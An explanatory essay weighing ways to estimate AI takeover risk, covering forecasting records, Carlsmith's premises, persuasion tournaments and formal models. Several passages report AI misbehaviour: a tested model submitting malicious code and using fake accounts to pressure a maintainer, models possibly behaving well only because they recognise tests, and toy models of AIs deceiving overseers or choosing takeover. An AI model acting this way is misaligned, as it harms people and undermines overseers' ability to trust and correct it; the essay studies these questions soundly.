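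Another argument is that forecasters' scores reveal very little about how well they judge rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 per cent. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The cautious forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing the other forecaster score better would take something like a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

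Those huge numbers depend on the set-up. Suppose both forecasters instead answer the same questions, all about rare events. Of 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, about five should happen, while the cautious forecaster's answers imply ten. A couple of thousand such questions would probably be enough to detect the habit. The right tournament could therefore measure how much people exaggerate the chance of rare events, at least when the exaggeration is this simple. It is still harder to establish whether skill at judging the chance of floods or coups carries over to judging AI risk.

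The defence is to score people on questions about AI that resolve sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this is worthwhile for milestones, and a large set of results became available in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

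| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
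| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. He had also given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

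Progress sped up after 2024, and many forecasters expected it to slow down again. That one mistake would have spoiled most of the forecasts in the table, so the five misses aren't separate failures. They still matter for how people weigh the groups. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives these risk estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', since trained generalists tend to forecast better than specialists. However, the specialists have now forecast the pace of AI better than the superforecasters have.

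Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the most worried people in the debate, also have a forecasting record. Both reviewed Carlsmith's report, and both helped to write AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75 per cent. They had overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of the superforecasters' error. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

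None of this measures anyone's accuracy on whether AI will take over. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises in 2023 reached a low estimate mainly because of the later premises, not because they expected AI to come late. Raising their medians for the first two premises to 100 per cent lifts the product only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Events have not yet tested their forecasts on the later premises.

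### Whether argument narrows the gap

Forecasters can't yet learn from the outcome, but they might learn from each other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks spend months forecasting, arguing and revising, and paid those who persuaded others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 per cent. For extinction, the medians were 0.38 and 3 per cent.

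Few people changed their minds. The experts also disagreed widely with each other. A quarter put the probability of extinction at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They also warn that forecasters in a later tournament might agree more closely just because they started from the published medians and made only small changes.

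The institute then ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly looked for the source of their disagreement. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither side changed its estimate much. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Much of the disagreement came from general views about how the world works, such as how quickly societies change. The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the worried side gave 40 per cent.

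These results suggest that putting a number on each step doesn't let people settle their differences by discussion, but they don't show that the numbers are meaningless. People who answered at random would have had no reason to keep the same answers for months, or to agree much more closely about one period than another.

A third study tried to find better questions. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their view of the risk, and arranged the events in "conditional trees", which show how the forecast should change with each answer. A useful question has to be open, and its answer has to matter. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20 per cent, gives some event a one in four chance of happening, and would go up to 35 per cent if it did. She must then go down to 15 per cent if it doesn't, because her average over the two cases has to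 equal her present estimate:

0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.20

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how their estimates would change with the answers, and the average question due by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites. This measure is based on how the forecasters said they would change their estimates, and it will take until 2030 to see whether they do. A forecaster who wrote down a planned change and then didn't make it would at least have to explain why.

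### Evidence for each premise since 2021

Carlsmith's first two premises have changed the most. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, which demonstrates much of the advanced capability that an APS system needs. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. But a system can fail to write a decent paper and still meet Carlsmith's definition. Agentic planning and strategic awareness are harder to judge because there is no agreed test for them.

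The revenue in Todd's table is strong evidence of demand for capable AI. But Carlsmith was unsure about incentives because useful systems might be collections of narrow tools rather than strategic planners. As Todd predicted, companies have put a lot of effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which makes the narrow alternative less likely. A reader could reasonably put both premises well above 90 per cent.

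The best baseline for alignment and power-seeking is *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), published two years after Carlsmith's report. It combined published work with interviews with six researchers, none of them a sceptic. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, and some of these failures had hurt people. One AI system used in American healthcare was supposed to find the sickest patients but predicted the cost of their care instead. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who were no sicker. In one experiment with faulty objectives, more capable systems strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes quite suddenly.

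The evidence that systems learn the wrong goal from a good objective was much weaker. Hadshar found examples only in demonstrations, such as an agent that learned to go to the upper right corner of a maze because the cheese had always been there in training. Researchers could see what the agent did but could not tell whether it had a goal. For power-seeking, Hadshar knew of no convincing case outside toy environments. Language models sometimes produced text expressing a desire for power, but they may have been copying their training data. Cases were lacking possibly because the systems of 2023 did not pursue goals persistently enough, in which case they should appear as agents improve.

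At least one case looks like this. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test it had run in July. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without its usual safeguards on hacking, submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

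Nobody intended the model to manipulate a stranger, and the fake accounts were a way to gain influence over that person. This is closer to Carlsmith's idea of misaligned power-seeking than anything in Hadshar's review. But it was a brief attempt to get some code accepted, which is very far from trying to keep power over humanity, and the testers had removed protections that a customer's version would have.

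The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model did not attack less frequently, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when researchers asked it separately. This result is relevant to Thorstad's argument that the moral understanding of language models is a reason to expect only mild misalignment. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The replays suggest that a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and act against it during a task.

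Thorstad could reply that evidence of ordinary bad behaviour isn't enough, because the premises need agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. One case of a manipulated programmer is weak evidence that an AI would go as far as disempowering humanity.

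Hadshar relied partly on mathematical proofs to fill this gap, and Thorstad disputes how much they prove. In the best-known proof, an agent chooses between states that lead to different numbers of further states. Suppose it can either shut down, which leads to no further states, or enter a room with two places to stand, and each of the three outcomes has a different reward. The highest reward is in the room in two thirds of the possible arrangements, so "most" reward functions favour staying on. Adding more places to the room raises that share.

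Thorstad's objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, an invented network of many harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The same method of counting states favours Dreamland, so engineers could make most agents safe by offering it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents want. Thorstad adds that training does not shuffle an agent's values at random, the same point Garfinkel made with his toy car. The proofs therefore imply little about trained systems without further assumptions about the training.

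More hopefully, newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The first explanation would mean that practical alignment is getting easier, and the second that developers face the problem Ofria had with his simulated organisms. Researchers would need tests that the models can't recognise, or a way to look inside the models and see what they are aiming at, to know which explanation is right.

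### Moving the first two premises to 100 per cent

A reader who takes the recent evidence as settling feasibility and incentives, and leaves everything else in Carlsmith's calculation alone, gets

1.00 × 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

or 9.9 per cent. The answer nearly doubles because the first two premises had taken away 48 per cent of the probability. If these are the only changes, events can't push the product any higher, however fast AI improves.

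But the other credences should probably change too. Carlsmith conditioned the alignment premise on APS systems being feasible by 2070, not on their being feasible by 2026. His 40 per cent therefore has to cover arrival in the 2020s and arrival in the 2060s, and he was counting on almost fifty years of further learning when he chose it. Suppose that 20 of his 65 percentage points for feasibility belonged to arrival before 2035 and the other 45 to later dates. Suppose also that incentives are equally strong in both cases, and that he would have given the alignment premise 58 per cent if arrival was early and 32 per cent if it was late. The average is the 40 per cent he wrote down:

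(20 × 0.58 + 45 × 0.32) / 65 = 0.40

If he learns that arrival is early, he should move to 58 per cent without changing his mind about anything else. The product is then 14.3 per cent. The split is invented, but anyone who thinks alignment research needs time has to adjust in this direction.

Early arrival also leaves more than forty years before the deadline for a system to do a trillion dollars of damage and for that damage to grow into a takeover, compared with five years if such a system first became feasible in 2065. The extra time should raise the fourth and fifth credences somewhat, although it would also give people longer to recover from a failure and learn from it.

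Some of what came with early arrival supports a lower estimate. The systems that arrived are language models, which understand instructions and moral reasons far better than the agents that chased green arrows and boat-race targets. Failures such as the one in July are turning up in tests while they still do little harm. Someone who gives these facts a lot of weight could lower the alignment premise to 20 per cent. Even with the first two premises treated as certain, the result would then be 4.9 per cent, slightly less than Carlsmith's original answer.

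Early arrival is also some reason, though a limited one, to trust the people who expected it. Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave feasibility by 2070 almost the same probability but reached very different final answers, so its coming true would hardly help anyone choose between them. Kokotajlo's early date for APS systems deserves some credit, but it was a forecast about the speed of progress, and he and Thorstad disagree mostly about what goals the systems will have and whether people can stop them.

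Evidence on those later questions is thin. No misaligned system has done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage. Small incidents show how developers and governments respond when the stakes are low, but they may respond differently to a system that is making a great deal of money or resisting them. Exercises in finding and shutting down a rogue agent could give some evidence about containment, but only for agents weak enough to test safely. The last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Experiments could at most show what kind of future the systems would be likely to create, and people would still have to decide how good or bad that future was.

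## Whether any decomposition is the model that was asked for

New evidence can change the credences in Carlsmith's chain, but the chain still consists of credences. Cowen wanted a peer-reviewed paper with explicit assumptions, a mechanism that produces the disaster, parameters fitted to data, and testable predictions. Carlsmith's report does well on assumptions and partly meets his requirements for mechanism, testing and review, but it has no parameters estimated from data.

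### Carlsmith's report against Cowen's criteria

The assumptions are explicit enough for other people to dispute, as the reviewers did. Carlsmith defined the systems that worried him, set a date and a dollar threshold, and put a credence on every step. Readers can replace any number they dislike, but they can't see how he got from his reasons to his numbers. If someone persuaded him that the boat-race example is irrelevant to modern AI, we couldn't work out from the report whether his 40 per cent for the alignment premise should fall to 39 or to 20.

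He also describes a mechanism in words. Training gives a system faulty objectives, power helps it pursue them, competition pushes people to deploy it anyway, and they fail to stop it. But the calculation uses only the six credences, which would multiply to 5.1 per cent whatever the premises were about.

The report falls furthest short of the demand for data. An epidemiologist can use case counts to estimate how many people each infected person infects, put that figure into equations that track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered, and compare the predictions with next month's cases. Carlsmith looked at other people's forecasts for his first premise but chose all six probabilities by judgement.

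One blogger who took up Cowen's challenge did fit a parameter to data. He multiplied the chance of losing control of AI by the chance that this would be catastrophic. For control, he proposed using the results of a competition in which researchers try to find hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a neural network. For catastrophe, he used a small collection of historical slave revolts, which began to succeed only where a large share of the population was enslaved, and put AI's share of GDP in place of that share. If g is AI's share of GDP, the chance of catastrophe after losing control is

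1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6g))

This gives about 8 per cent when AI produces a tenth of GDP, 50 per cent when it produces half and 92 per cent when it produces nine tenths. The blogger had little confidence in the coefficients and admitted that the comparison might wrongly assume machines share the human desire for freedom. Enslaved people wanted to be free, but the main dispute is whether AI systems will want anything similar. Carlsmith's 40 per cent has no data behind it, but at least it does not rely on data from such a different case.

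Some of Carlsmith's premises could fail a test, but the failure would be very weak evidence against them. His credences imply a 13.5 per cent chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 in the way he describes. Suppose a sceptic gives this a 0.1 per cent chance. If the damage happens, the evidence favours Carlsmith over the sceptic by 135 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.15 to 1, because Carlsmith also thought the damage unlikely.

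Other commenters doubted that any model of this subject could pass the test Cowen had in mind. One asked how someone ten million years ago could have modelled the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend of chimpanzees killing sloths to extrapolate. The forecaster would have had to speculate about things like weapons. The example shows that a claim can be true without such a model, though many false claims also lack one.

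Carlsmith did not send the 2021 report to a journal. The commissioned reviewers did some of a referee's work, but they could not reject the report. *AI Survival Stories*, also a decomposition, did appear in a journal. Cowen still cared about journal publication in 2025. When a critic found errors in the forecasting model behind AI 2027, he called the critique excellent and said the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. One of his opponents thought this was an odd lesson to draw from a critique of a bad model, but a reader replied that referees might have caught the errors before publication.

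### Deriving the outcome from behaviour

An economist's model usually predicts what each actor will do from what it wants and is able to do. Suppose an AI can keep working for a company, which gives it resources it values at 10, or try to take over, which gives it 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It will try whenever its chance of success is above 10 per cent. The company can pay 3 for oversight that cuts this chance from 15 per cent to 5. The company would lose 10 in a takeover, so without oversight it loses 1.5 on average. That is less than the oversight costs, so the company doesn't buy it. The AI then tries to take over, and the risk of takeover is 15 per cent.

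In this invented example, the payoffs determine how likely the company is to be careless and the AI to rebel, so nobody has to estimate either probability. If a regulator fined companies 2 for going without oversight, going without it would cost 3.5 on average, and the company would pay 3 for oversight instead. The AI's chance of success would then be too low to make an attempt worthwhile, and the risk would fall to zero. To find the effect of the same fine using Carlsmith's chain, someone would have to come up with new credences for several premises.

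The 15 per cent is still an assumption. Estimating a realistic risk with such a model would require knowing how likely a real AI is to succeed with and without oversight, and there is no more data on that than on Carlsmith's premises.

Cowen himself suggested models of this type in 2023. In his Marginal Revolution post about Hendrycks, he wrote that if AIs are indifferent to risk, people might be able to get the best possible result from a contract with them. An employer can do this with a human worker by charging a fixed fee and letting the worker keep all the profit, so that the worker bears the full cost of slacking. But the contract works only if the worker can't take the company. The AI in the example can try to, so the terms of its contract matter less than its chance of succeeding.

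*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a post responding to Cowen, uses a textbook model of trade. Each trader starts with some goods, trades at market prices and ends up with the affordable combination they like best. One trader is a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else before trading begins and take their goods. The post proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and that no equilibrium gives it more utility. The proof is simple, because an AI that owns everything has at least as much of each good as it could get by trading.

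The post concedes that the model doesn't show that an AI will be able to kill everyone, or that developers will give it goals that make killing worthwhile. These are the points on which Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel disagreed with Carlsmith. The model is meant to make sceptics say which of these points they reject.

The result also depends on the assumption that nobody produces anything. A commenter pointed out that people who stay alive can make things the AI wants. If people own goods worth 90 to the AI, and trading with them would bring it 10 a year, an AI that cares equally about each of the next twenty years does better by trading than by taking the goods. Taking them becomes the better choice again if the AI can build machines to do the work more cheaply. Unlike Carlsmith's arithmetic, the model therefore has a mechanism that people can argue about and extend, but it doesn't help anyone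 decide whether the risk is 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

Narrower questions may be easier to model. Another commenter offered $300 for a model of how much more capable a system becomes for each extra unit of resources it uses to improve itself. In the factory-building computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can also keep producing better versions of itself, but nobody expects this to lead to explosive improvement. Carlsmith's fifth premise depends partly on which of these AI research resembles, because people have less time to recover from a disaster if AI improves very suddenly.

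### A network of uncertainties

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to go beyond a single chain of probabilities by mapping the questions on which people disagree about AI and how the answers affect each other. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which Martin, Chrisman and Englander wrote while working on the project, presents a model that anyone can run in a web browser. The model has about 150 parts, arranged in a diagram whose arrows show which estimates affect which others.

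Users set six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's premises, and the software shows the running product after each step. One set of answers in the article gives a risk of 0.37 per cent. Users can also load the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers and compare them with their own.

The next input is the amount of uncertainty about each answer. One option fits a bell curve to the log odds of the reviewers' answers on each premise, then repeatedly draws a value for each premise and multiplies the values together. Half of the results are below 1 per cent, about a tenth are above 17 per cent and a twentieth are above 27 per cent. The article treats these as the shares of experts who would hold such views. But the software draws each premise independently, which breaks up the answers of people who were pessimistic throughout, as Bates's shuffling did. Three of the twelve published reviewers, or a quarter,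 gave an overall answer of 30 per cent or more.

The article does avoid Bates's mistake about averages. As users widen the ranges around Carlsmith's credences, the median risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly moves. If they started from a list of conditions for survival instead, wider ranges would raise the median risk. Martin and colleagues say both changes in the median are illusory for anyone who wants the probability of catastrophe.

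The last set of inputs covers the outside view. Users consider five comparisons, such as how often past predictions of human extinction were right and what usually happens when a more intelligent species arrives. One reason to distrust predictions of disaster is "sleepwalk bias", the habit of forecasting as if nobody will react to the warnings. Users estimate the risk these comparisons suggest and decide how much weight to give them. A weight of 3 on the Carlsmith chain makes it count three times as much as the outside view. The software then gives an estimate from each and a combined estimate.

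This makes the assumptions easier to inspect than in a long report, and people can immediately see how much changing an answer affects the result. But the inputs are still credences, and so are the weights. Users estimate how likely people are to deploy a dangerous system, and the software calculates from that estimate without modeling the choices of any company or AI.

Martin found out how awkward this can be when he discussed the model at a workshop. The participants noticed that even if alignment were very hard, some careful developers could still have aligned systems to use in defence. Anyone estimating the damage premise would therefore have to average in their head over worlds with and without such defenders, with and without early warnings, and with fast and slow progress. In a model built from behaviour, the number of defenders would depend on what developers chose to do. The participants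 also thought a trillion dollars of damage was a strange intermediate stage for a quiet coup, or for a takeover in which people hand over power legally.

Martin and colleagues hoped that a shared model would help opposing sides agree. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations, including oil companies and environmental groups, agreed on a plan after a model focused the discussion on particular assumptions and options. The platforms already existed, whereas people who disagree about AI takeover have no comparable object to examine together.

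### Krishnan's equation

Rohit Krishnan's Drake-style equation is simpler than the MTAIR model, though its chain is longer than Carlsmith's. He set it out in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*:

Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The letters stand for the probabilities that an AI is really intelligent, is agentic, can act in the world, is uncontrollable, is unique, has an alien morality, improves itself, is deceptive, and develops fast. If each of the nine probabilities is 50 per cent, their product is 0.2 per cent, and if each is 80 per cent, it is 13 per cent. Krishnan's own estimate was much lower than Carlsmith's.

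He assumed that the factors are independent because one can occur without another, such as when an AI is deceptive but still controllable. But the factors may still tend to occur together. He also said he wasn't very worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, because people would adjust each number with the other factors in mind. That adjustment would make the numbers conditional probabilities after all.

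Krishnan's answer may differ from Carlsmith's partly because of what his equation leaves out. The equation counts an AI as scary only if it is unique, because Krishnan expects competing AIs to hold each other back. Carlsmith thought many competing AIs could disempower humanity together, and he did not require self-improvement or deception either.

A reader pointed out that, unlike the share of stars with planets in the original Drake equation, how controllable an AI is depends on how people respond to it, and they may use other AIs to help. Multiplying nine fixed numbers leaves the user to imagine that response. Krishnan still found the exercise useful, because just listing the variables made him much more sympathetic to people with safety concerns, which had seemed silly to him at first.

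### Whether expert judgement can take the place of a model

Martin argued in the comments on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that the chain is already a model of how the world might end, because it goes through a series of causes in which each step assumes the ones before it. He thought formal models could supply some of the inputs, such as when powerful AI will arrive, and saw nothing wrong with asking experts for the rest. To judge how likely the United States and China are to fight over Taiwan, governments run war games and consult specialists, and nobody expects a mathematical model. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but no equation can predict whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. Even the COVID models combined equations for the spread of the virus with looser assumptions about how the public would behave.

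Another commenter thought Cowen instead wanted a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves. Cowen would probably say that the claim "misaligned AI can cause catastrophes" was the part that needed a model. Martin replied that equations were the wrong tool for predicting how governments behave, and that people who study the effects of climate change also have to ask experts how governments might respond to waves of refugees. The commenter answered that economists distinguish a model from the results of a survey, and that Cowen was not asking for a survey.

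Martin is right that a demand for equations at every step would rule out most work on war. But specialists on Taiwan know the two governments, their armed forces and many earlier crises. Carlsmith's reviewers had no earlier AI takeovers to study, and their answers differed by a factor of millions. Political scientists also have formal models of why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Those models explain what makes war more likely, though they don't give the probability of a particular war. A similar model of AI developers and their systems could be useful even if its users still had to ask experts for the numbers.

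### Economists' models of existential risk

Economists have mostly used models to work out what people should do about a risk of a given size. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a fixed yearly chance of ending humanity. If that chance is 1 per cent, and the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fairly slowly as people get richer, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times as rich if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit shrinks faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, they should not run the AI at all on either assumption. Jones calls the 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say more about how extinction would happen. In one of their cases,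 an AI that has taken over maximises the output of something people don't need, which leaves nothing to keep them alive. Extinction follows from the AI's objective, but readers have to supply the probability that it has such an objective. They also have to supply the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, and that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them later. If all four are 50 per cent, the risk is 18.75 per cent.

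Neither paper derives the size of the risk, so an economic model still needs judgements like Carlsmith's. In Jones's model, the difference between a risk of 1 and 2 per cent a year can determine whether people should use the AI for 40 years or not at all. Anyone applying the model needs an estimate of that risk, and a decomposition is one of the few sources. This also weakens Cowen's argument that a risk of 30 per cent or more ought to have a model by now, because people can model the basic mechanics, as Growiec and Prettner did, and still be unable to say whether the risk is 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent.

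### Cowen's response

A commenter under *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* answered the challenge with a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AIs are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The commenter thought it too simple to be strong evidence and sent it to Cowen. According to the commenter, our only source for the exchange, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That response fits his request for models that people can test against data, since a simulation can have a mechanism without being reliable evidence about the world.

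Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, had a market on whether Cowen would publicly agree by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an "actual mathematical model" of the risk. In *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Brenton suggested that the MTAIR model might lead Cowen to agree. He does not seem to have acknowledged that model or any other before the deadline, so under the market's rules the answer is no. Because the market depended on Cowen's public agreement, its outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the models.

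In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), he returned to his first assumption, that people select the AIs that please them. He wrote that consumers push AI models towards usefulness and flattery, while armed forces, which want weapons that work, push them towards obedience. He concluded that the pressures are "relatively benign" and that the main danger comes from evil or badly mistaken people giving the orders. Like the argument he had criticised in Hendrycks's paper, this one has no formal model, though he did not attach an extreme probability to it. It also leaves out Carlsmith's worry that a system could please its users while it is weak and still have other objectives.

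His views on journals may be changing too. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026) quotes a post in which he pictures economics papers with one button that updates the results with new data and another that reruns them under five other plausible sets of assumptions. A paper would have no single official version. Referees could still check the original, but readers would mostly look at versions that no referee had seen. The MTAIR model already works a little like this, since users can change the inputs and get different answers.

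Cowen signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both enormous wealth and large job losses. Signing it comes close to accepting Carlsmith's first premise, but it does not commit him to the premises about misalignment and takeover.

By September 2026 he was asking worried people for predictions that investors could use. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from people concerned about AI safety was mostly optimistic. Yglesias (2026) recalls in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that some of it was to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful before it becomes dangerous has good reason to buy such shares, so their success supports the premises about feasibility and demand. Investors would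 also survive a trillion-dollar accident and could collect on a bet that prices would fall. But nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, and a bet on permanent disempowerment would pay only if the AIs in charge respected the winner's property.
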